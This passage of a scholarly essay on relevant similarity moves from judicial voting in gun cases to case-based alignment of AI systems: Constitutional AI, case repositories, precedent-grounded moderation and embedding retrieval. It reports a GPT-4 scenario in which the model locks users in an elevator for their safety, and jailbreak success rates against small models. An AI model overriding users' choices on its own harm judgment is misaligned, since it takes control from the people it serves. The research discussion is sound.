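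Party allegiance doesn't explain this split. Republican presidents had appointed six of the nine justices, and five of those six disagreed with Thomas. Republican presidents had also appointed all three appeal judges whose decision the Supreme Court reversed. But *Rahimi* is a single case with an unusually unsympathetic defendant, so it can't show that judges' politics make no difference in other gun cases.

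### What a pattern of votes can show

Researchers could compare the votes of judges appointed by presidents of different parties across a large number of gun cases, as they have for many other kinds of case. According to Kahan and colleagues, these studies tend to find that a judge's ideology explains a statistically significant part of how she votes. On federal appeals courts, where judges usually sit in panels of three, the strength of this effect can depend on the other two judges.

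Most potential disputes never reach a judge, because people rarely sue or appeal if they know they will lose. Kahan and colleagues imagine that in 99.99% of potential disputes, everybody can see that judges of all political parties would give the same answer, so nobody brings them. Only the remaining 0.01%, in which the law is unclear, reach court. A researcher who studied only those would greatly overestimate how much politics affects the law as a whole. A researcher could also underestimate it, since people may stay out of court because they expect every available judge to share a bias against them.

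Another difficulty is that researchers usually classify a decision for a union as liberal and a decision for an employer as conservative, whatever the judge's reasons. Douglas and Bork would both appear to vote according to their politics, and so would a judge who wanted to harm the other party's voters. This classification can't distinguish a judge who relies on a view of what the law is for from one who is abusing her position.

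In gun cases, judges appointed by presidents of different parties might vote differently for several reasons, all of which could produce the same votes. One judge might give weight to a historical law that another dismisses as an oddity. They might disagree about the law's purpose, or agree on its purpose but disagree about how broad a principle the law supports, as Roberts and Thomas did. A judge might also choose the result first and then the history to support it.

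Even with careful controls, a correlation may not show what caused it. Pryor found that laughter during oral argument in the Supreme Court was associated with the justices' votes, after controlling for other political and strategic influences. He thinks the pleasant mood may have affected the justices without their knowing it. Perhaps it did, but justices may also laugh more easily with a lawyer they already agree with.

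An experiment could separate some of these possibilities. Researchers could give each judge the text of a surety law and ask whether it supports disarming a person under a court order, either a violent husband or a violent political protester. If the facts about the threat were the same, a judge's view of how broad a principle the law supports should not depend on which person she read about. If liberal and conservative judges gave different answers about the protester depending on his cause, that would be evidence of bias. If they disagreed in the same way about both people, the disagreement would more likely be about the history or about how much danger justifies taking away a gun.

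### Precedents that a judge would not have chosen

These results apply only partly to people arguing about ethics, because judges have to follow a binding precedent even when they disagree with it, as *Why Precedent in Law (and Elsewhere) Is Not Totally (or Even Substantially) About Analogy* emphasizes. In *Rahimi*, Justices Sonia Sotomayor and Ketanji Brown Jackson both made clear that they disagreed with *Bruen* but applied it anyway.

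A judge who dislikes a precedent but cannot overrule it can escape it only by distinguishing it, so we might expect her to feel more pressure than our doctors do to see the new case as different. The psychiatrist is free to give up the verdict in *Tarasoff*. If he still accepts it, he probably believes it was right, and he has less reason to hope that the next case will be unlike it. On the other hand, a judge has to publish her reasons and an appeal court may reverse her, while a doctor on a committee may never have to explain himself to anyone outside it.

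Historical analogy also serves a different purpose from moral analogy. Under *Bruen*, an old gun law is evidence of what the right to bear arms has always allowed. A judge can rely on it without thinking that the legislators who passed it were wise or decent. Many legislators of the eighteenth and nineteenth centuries protected slavery or left women without legal rights against their husbands. Roberts and Thomas could therefore disagree about the surety laws without disagreeing about whether Rahimi ought to have a gun. The oncologist and the psychiatrist, by contrast, compare their patient with Poddar to decide what the doctor ought to do, and they can't keep their own views on that out of the comparison.

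## Shared case collections for AI systems

An AI system that advises the public has to answer far more questions than a hospital committee could discuss, and its developers must decide in advance how it should treat questions they have never seen. They often do this by writing principles, and some researchers want to add a *case base*, a collection of decided cases for the system to follow. The problem of relevant similarity then returns, because a person or a program has to decide which old cases a new question resembles.

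### When models read the same principle differently

Principles leave a lot open, which is one reason to want cases. In Anthropic's *Constitutional AI* method, people write a list of principles, and a language model uses them to criticize and revise its own answers and to choose the better of two answers. These revisions and choices then become training data.

He, Nadeem and colleagues (2025), in *Statutory Construction and Interpretation for Artificial Intelligence*, point out that the result depends on how the model interprets each principle. They had GPT-4 run an imaginary elevator under Isaac Asimov's Three Laws of Robotics, the first of which forbids a robot to injure people or let them come to harm. In the scenario, a deadly virus had put the city under lockdown. When a couple asked for the lobby, the model locked them in to keep them safe. It later let them out, reasoning that holding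 them longer would do more harm than good.

He and colleagues also had five openly available models judge replies from real conversations against 56 rules adapted from Anthropic's constitution for its model Claude. For 20 of the rules, at least one model disagreed with the others in more than half of the conversations. For two of those rules, about universal equality and about wanting only humanity's benefit, at least one model disagreed in more than 85% of the conversations.

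They measure such disagreement by its *entropy*. If *p*(*y*) is the share of models that give the judgment *y*, then

H = −Σ *p*(*y*) log *p*(*y*)

On a yes-or-no question, the entropy H, measured in bits, is 0 when all five models agree, about 0.72 when they split four to one, and about 0.97 when they split three to two. For the five rules that divided the models most, He and colleagues tried twelve instructions borrowed from the interpretation of statutes, such as reading a rule narrowly by its text or broadly by its purpose. Entropy was highest, or nearly so, when the models got no instruction. But models that are all told to read a rule narrowly will agree more often whether or not the narrow reading is right.

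The 85% figure may overstate the problem, because the original principles ask a model to choose the better of two replies, while the reworded rules set requirements for every reply. Models may well disagree about whether a reply about bicycle repair "clearly" recognizes a right to equality. He and colleagues list *stare decisis*, the doctrine that courts follow earlier rulings, among the legal safeguards that this kind of training lacks, but they did not test whether precedents would reduce the disagreement.

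### Assembling a case repository

*Case Repositories* (Feng, Chen and colleagues, 2023) proposes supplying such precedents through a collection of questions that people might ask an AI system, each with judgments about which kinds of answer are appropriate. The paper illustrates the process with legal advice. Different people decide what is relevant at each stage.

The researchers first collected 33 seed questions, many from a Reddit forum on legal advice. In one, the owner of a mobile game company that sells user data and shows advertisements asks what the company's legal strategy should include. The researchers looked for questions where values might conflict, so they decided which disputes the repository would cover.

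They then held six online workshops with 20 legal experts, in groups of three or four. The experts considered five kinds of answer: a warning that the question may break the rules, a refusal that recommends a professional, a general answer, a specific answer that cites facts, and a follow-up question. They discussed which answers were appropriate and identified the features that mattered to their choice, called *key dimensions*. For the game company, these included where it operates, whether minors play its games and what data its advertisers collect. A key dimension is much like a factor, except that it can take many values.

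Next, GPT-4 wrote variants of a question by changing one dimension at a time. The experts had chosen the advertisers' data collection as a dimension. When asked for three variants on it, the model came up with advertisers who collect nothing, advertisers who collect data separately, and advertisers who collect data and share it with the company.

In the last stage, members of the public rate each kind of answer from 1 to 5 for how appropriate it is, how likely it is to harm them, and how likely it is to harm others who ask the same question. They can also edit the variants. The public therefore supplies the verdicts, but the ratings don't show which details of the case affected those verdicts.

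A verdict in this repository is about what the AI system should say, which can make agreement easier. If a doctor asks whether to tell her patient's sister about an inherited cancer, the oncologist and the psychiatrist might both give their highest rating to a general answer that explains the considerations on each side. That answer is sensible, but the doctor still has to decide. A system that sent a clinic's letters to relatives would have to decide whether to write to the sister.

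The choice of experts can also hide a disagreement. A workshop of geneticists might name the sister's age, the test's accuracy and the chance of successful treatment, but not whether the patient has endangered anyone. GPT-4 would then write no pair of cases that differ only in that respect. A thousand ratings might not reveal whether the public thinks a patient's harmlessness matters, just as three cases with dangerous patients did not reveal it to our two doctors.

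Feng and colleagues propose a process, but they don't report any experiment in which a repository improved an AI system's answers, or show that it resolves disputes between people with different values.

### Letting past decisions bind

Two of the same researchers did run an experiment. Chen and Zhang (2025), in *Case Law Grounding*, compared decisions based on past cases with decisions based on written guidelines. Their case method has three steps:

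1. A program retrieves the 15 past cases whose text is most similar to the new one.
2. A person or a language model marks each of these as a precedent or as not applying.
3. The most common verdict among the chosen precedents becomes the decision. If there is a tie, the precedent with the most similar text settles it.

Chen and Zhang save labour by not requiring anyone to say why a case is a good precedent, although they accept that full arguments help with difficult judgments.

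They tested the method on two tasks. The first was to decide whether moderators should keep or remove a comment in r/Games, r/Coronavirus or r/AmItheAsshole, a Reddit community where people ask others to judge their personal conflicts. The second was to rate the toxicity of a social media post from 1 to 5. The raters belonged to two groups, people who had seen toxic posts but never been targeted by one, and people who had also been targets. Thirty-five Reddit users and 60 people from a survey platform took part, and a version of GPT-4 did the same tasks. The correct answer was the moderators' actual decision in the first task and the group's average rating, rounded to a whole number, in the second.

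The table shows how much more accurate decisions were with cases than with guidelines, in percentage points.

| Task and group | People | Language model |
|---|---|---|
| Toxicity: had seen toxic posts, never a target | 16.7 | 23.6 |
| Toxicity: had also been a target | 19.1 | 20.8 |
| Moderation: r/Coronavirus | 23.3 | 23.9 |
| Moderation: r/Games | 16.0 | 32.9 |
| Moderation: r/AmItheAsshole | 3.3 (not significant) | 10.6 (not significant) |

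These are large gains, but reading the precedents was apparently not enough to produce them. After choosing precedents, participants also made their own decisions, which the precedents did not bind. In the four groups where the case method helped, these free decisions were not significantly more accurate than decisions made with guidelines. Accuracy improved only when the chosen precedents determined the result. In r/AmItheAsshole, the pattern was reversed, and free decisions were 20 points more accurate than those made with guidelines. Chen and Zhang suspect that the moderators' leniency there contributed to this, but they don't have enough evidence to confirm it.

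Some results rest on very small samples, with one batch of ten comments for people in r/Coronavirus and two batches for those in r/Games. The toxicity comparison also mixes the effect of using cases with the effect of having information about the group, because both groups received the same guidelines but each had its own past ratings to draw on. A guideline written for people who had been targets of abuse might have closed part of the gap.

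The experiment measures how well people can reproduce a community's decisions. Volunteer moderators need to do this, and the case method seems to work well for it. But the method would also reproduce the community's prejudices, and the experiment did not test whether people who disagreed about a comment came to agree.

### What a retrieval score counts as similar

The program in the first step uses an *embedding*, which turns each text into a long list of numbers so that texts with similar meanings tend to get similar lists. It then compares two lists, *a* and *b*, by their *cosine similarity*:

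similarity = (*a* · *b*) / (|*a*| × |*b*|)

The top line multiplies each number in one list by the matching number in the other and adds up the results. The bottom line corrects for the size of the numbers.

A toy version with three numbers per case shows how much depends on the list:

| Case | Serious harm | Dangerous patient | Illness in a family |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inherited cancer | 1 | 0 | 1 |
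| *Tarasoff* | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Cured syphilis, sister at no risk | 0 | 0 | 1 |

The cancer case has a similarity of 0.5 to *Tarasoff* and about 0.71 to the syphilis case, so the program retrieves the precedent for silence first. Doubling the numbers for serious harm raises the similarity to *Tarasoff* to 0.8 and lowers the similarity to the syphilis case to about 0.45, so the program retrieves the precedent for a warning first, even though the facts of the three cases are the same.

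A retrieval score therefore fixes a standard of relevance. It ranks the old cases for each new one, and a different way of computing it would give a different ranking, but it doesn't justify the ranking it gives. If the psychiatrist asks why *Tarasoff* came out closer to the cancer case than the syphilis case did, the only answer is that its numbers are closer. Those numbers reflect how people use words, which gives a doctor no reason to break a confidence. A real embedding also has many more numbers, and usually no single one stands for harm or danger, so the two doctors could not find the weight they disagreed about.

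Chen and Zhang treat the score only as a reasonable stand-in for relevance, and they have people or a model check the results. This helps, but the checker can choose only from the precedents the program retrieved. When Chen and Zhang simulated very short lists, even a perfect checker would sometimes have gone wrong because no case on the list had the right verdict. The problem shrank as the lists grew.

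They also say that choosing precedents lets people focus on "more objective comparisons" than judging a case directly. This is doubtful because the language model's instructions define a relevant past decision as one where the new comment "exhibits some similarities to the past comment." Westen argued that any two people are similar in some way, and the same is true of comments, so the model must be using a narrower standard that nobody has written down. The model is also given each past verdict when it judges relevance, and the verdicts may influence its judgment, as outcomes influenced Braman and Nelson's participants. Researchers could check for this by hiding the verdicts.

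A better defence of the score is that if precedents with similar text predict what the moderators of r/Games will do, then similarity of text is a good enough guide to what those moderators care about. But this test needs a verdict to compare the prediction with, and the two doctors disagree about the verdict in the case of the cancer patient's sister.

### Matching structure instead of wording

An older approach compares how the parts of a case relate to each other. Blass and Forbus (2015), in *Moral Decision-Making by Analogy*, start with two stories in which a bomb threatens to kill nine guests in a restaurant. In the first, someone can throw the bomb onto the patio, where it will kill one guest, and in the second, someone can throw a guest onto the bomb. Most people in the original study accepted the first action and rejected the second, although the two stories use nearly the same words.

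Their program represents each story as a set of formal statements about who does what and what causes what, then looks for the best match between the two sets. In the patio story, the death is a side effect of saving the others, while in the other story it is the means of saving them. This distinction underlies the *principle of double effect*, which permits some harms as side effects but forbids them as means.

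They tested the program on eight such dilemmas, in four easily confused pairs. The program could merge similar solved cases into a generalization, in which each fact had a probability equal to the share of the merged cases that contained it. It ignored facts below a certain probability in later comparisons. When it had the other seven cases to work from and compared the new one with these generalizations, it answered all eight correctly, meaning that it matched the majority's verdict in the original study. However, a consistency check rejected any match that implied something known to be false, so the program could only give the correct answer or none.

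The program needed help to find structure, which may look like a less arbitrary standard than wording. Rules determined beforehand whether a choice involved killing, how many people it affected, whether it was an action or an omission, and whether it used someone as a means. Each solved case also included the facts that justified its verdict. Blass and Forbus say they supplied these facts and hope a later program will learn them. One clear advantage over an embedding is that someone who rejects the principle of double effect can see where it enters and object.

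The merging step can also preserve irrelevant features. Suppose the program merges *Tarasoff*, the man with tuberculosis and the bus driver with seizures. All three patients are a source of danger, so that fact gets a probability of 1 and stays in the generalization. All three are also men, and that stays in too if whoever encodes the cases mentions it. How often a feature appears among the decided cases doesn't show whether it contributed to their verdicts. Somebody also still has to decide whether a patient who forbids a warning counts as *causing* harm to his sister, which is factor ascription again.

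### A short rule with examples

More recent work uses cases to train a model. OpenAI's method of *deliberative alignment* teaches a model to reason about detailed safety rules before it answers. In *Reasoning over Precedents Alongside Statutes*, Jin, Wu and colleagues (2026) worry that long rules make models rigid. Their example is an instructor who wants students to attack a simple website hosted by the class. A rule against helping with any cyberattack would forbid the model from helping, although the exercise may be harmless.

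They compared a long set of rules with a brief instruction and some illustrative cases. When they only added this material to the models' prompts, the cases worked better than the long rules, but not always better than no safety material. One kind of disguised harmful request succeeded against a small Llama model 44% of the time with no safety material, 78% with the long rules and 72% with the cases. Against another small model, Deepthought-8B, it succeeded 84%, 56% and 48% of the time, respectively.

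They also trained the models on 500 harmful requests, which helped the Llama model much more than Deepthought-8B. The same attack then succeeded only 20% of the time against the Llama model. Against Deepthought-8B it still succeeded 76% of the time, down from 84% originally but far more than the 48% when the model could consult the cases. Both models also answered slightly more harmless requests than before, so they had not just learned to refuse everything.

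We can't tell how much of this is due to the cases, because Jin and colleagues did not test the brief instruction by itself. Perhaps the long rules were confusing. The training also avoided disputes about verdicts, because it used only requests that the researchers considered unsafe. A model lost a point for complying, got nothing for refusing without a reason and earned a point for refusing with some reasoning. Jin and colleagues found the reasoning generally sensible and did not have it graded. This scoring teaches a model to give a reason with its verdict, but it can't teach the model which of two competing reasons to prefer. The researchers accept that where to draw the line between safety and helpfulness is subjective.

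### Combining cases with principles

In *Alignment as Jurisprudence* (2026), the legal scholar Nicholas Caputo argues that AI systems need both cases and principles. He compares Constitutional AI to Dworkin's theory of law and the case repository to Sunstein's account of analogy. A principle such as fairness is vague until people see it applied, and a collection of cases doesn't determine how to extend it to a new case.

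His main objection to the repository is that experts choose the dimensions along which cases vary. This narrows the possible meanings of a case before the public sees it and excludes groups that the experts don't represent. He proposes a different procedure:

1. Members of the public discuss and choose principles.
2. A language model writes cases that test what each principle means.
3. People decide these cases and explain their decisions.
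4. Cases that involve several principles go to people who chose different ones.
5. Where those people reach the same verdict, the system can treat it as a fixed point for later cases.

Caputo calls the agreement in the last step incompletely theorized, in Sunstein's sense. But participants who agree only on a verdict may disagree about the next case, as our two doctors did. The participants' written explanations would at least give some warning of this.

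Even without the experts, a choice of dimensions remains, because no model can vary every feature of a case. Caputo hopes that a sense of which similarities matter will emerge as a model generates many different cases and people respond to them. But he argues elsewhere in the essay that such models tend to reproduce the majority view in their training data. If so, a feature that matters only to a minority might seldom appear in the generated cases, and this would be harder to notice than an omission from a short list drawn up by experts.

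Caputo wrote the essay in 2024 and says he has since begun collaborating with the researchers who proposed the repository. He therefore has some stake in its success, although his criticisms are fairly sharp. He also says the combined approach needs experiments to show whether it would work.

Other projects look at how groups might discuss such cases. *Botender* (2025) explores whether members of an online community can design their own AI bot by considering how it should behave in particular situations. *PolicyCraft* (2024) cites research suggesting that concrete cases help people see whether they disagree because a policy is ambiguous or because they want different outcomes. This would help our committee, because the doctors can rewrite their policy if they differ only about what "danger" means in it, but if the psychiatrist would want silence under any wording, they will just end up arguing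 about the new wording.

### Handling a similarity that people dispute

Suppose several hospitals build a shared case base for an AI system that helps decide when to contact patients' relatives. The oncologist and the psychiatrist both contribute verdicts but still disagree about whether a patient's harmlessness matters.

The hospitals could ask everyone to record a reason with each verdict. As in the reason model, a verdict with a recorded reason can settle cases that the bare verdict leaves open. Reasons would also reveal disagreements early. If the oncologist writes "a warning could save her" beside *Tarasoff* and the psychiatrist writes "he was going to kill her", a program could flag the difference and generate the case of Poddar's friend for both of them to decide. But the case base would still contain one verdict with two incompatible reasons, and the system could not follow both when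 deciding the case of the cancer patient's sister.

Each hospital could keep its own cases instead. Chen and Zhang's experiment supports this where communities can act independently. People who discuss games don't need the same rules as people who discuss a pandemic. But separate case bases leave disagreements within each community unresolved. In the toxicity task, if half of a group had rated a post 1 and half had rated it 5, the right answer would have been 3, which nobody had chosen. Separate case bases also fail when one decision affects two communities. If the patient's hospital protects his silence and his sister's hospital holds that relatives should always know, she will either get a warning or not, and the outcome will match only one hospital's view.

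They could also vote on which dimensions count. Feng and colleagues mention Pol.is, an online platform on which communities could propose cases and vote on how relevant they are to their members. Caputo wants public deliberation about the dimensions of similarity themselves. A vote gives the system a definite standard, and it lets people other than experts take part. But it can conflict with the same people's votes about cases. Suppose three members of a committee all think that a warning is justified only if the risk is serious enough and the patient's harmlessness is no obstacle:

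| Member | Is the risk serious enough? | Is harmlessness no obstacle? | Warn the sister? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Oncologist | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Psychiatrist | Yes | No | No |
| Third member | No | Yes | No |
| Majority | Yes | Yes | No |

The system will warn the sister if the members vote on the dimensions, but not if they vote on the case. Somebody has to decide beforehand which vote counts, and the members may well want whichever gives the result they prefer.

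A vote also leaves the losing side with a standard it rejects. Anthropic asked about a thousand Americans to help write a constitution for an AI system. Caputo notes that two groups of participants strongly disagreed about whether AI should prioritize the needs of marginalized communities, and that the majority's view prevailed in such disputes. He suggests protecting minorities with higher-order principles, as constitutional law does, but admits it isn't clear how to build these principles into a model. People would also have to agree on which disputes the principles cover.

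If the hospitals can't agree on any of this, they can name an authority to decide, such as a panel of doctors and patients. Courts have appeals for this purpose, and Caputo points out that the US Congress can pass a law when it thinks the courts have extended a precedent wrongly. Only this remedy can always produce an answer, and it makes clear who is responsible. Without an authority, an embedding or a programmer's choice may settle the question unnoticed. The psychiatrist can accept the panel's right to decide and still think it decided wrongly.

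The panel's ruling then goes into the case base. If the panel writes only that the system should not contact this patient's twenty-year-old sister, the doctors will disagree about what the ruling implies for a forty-year-old sister.
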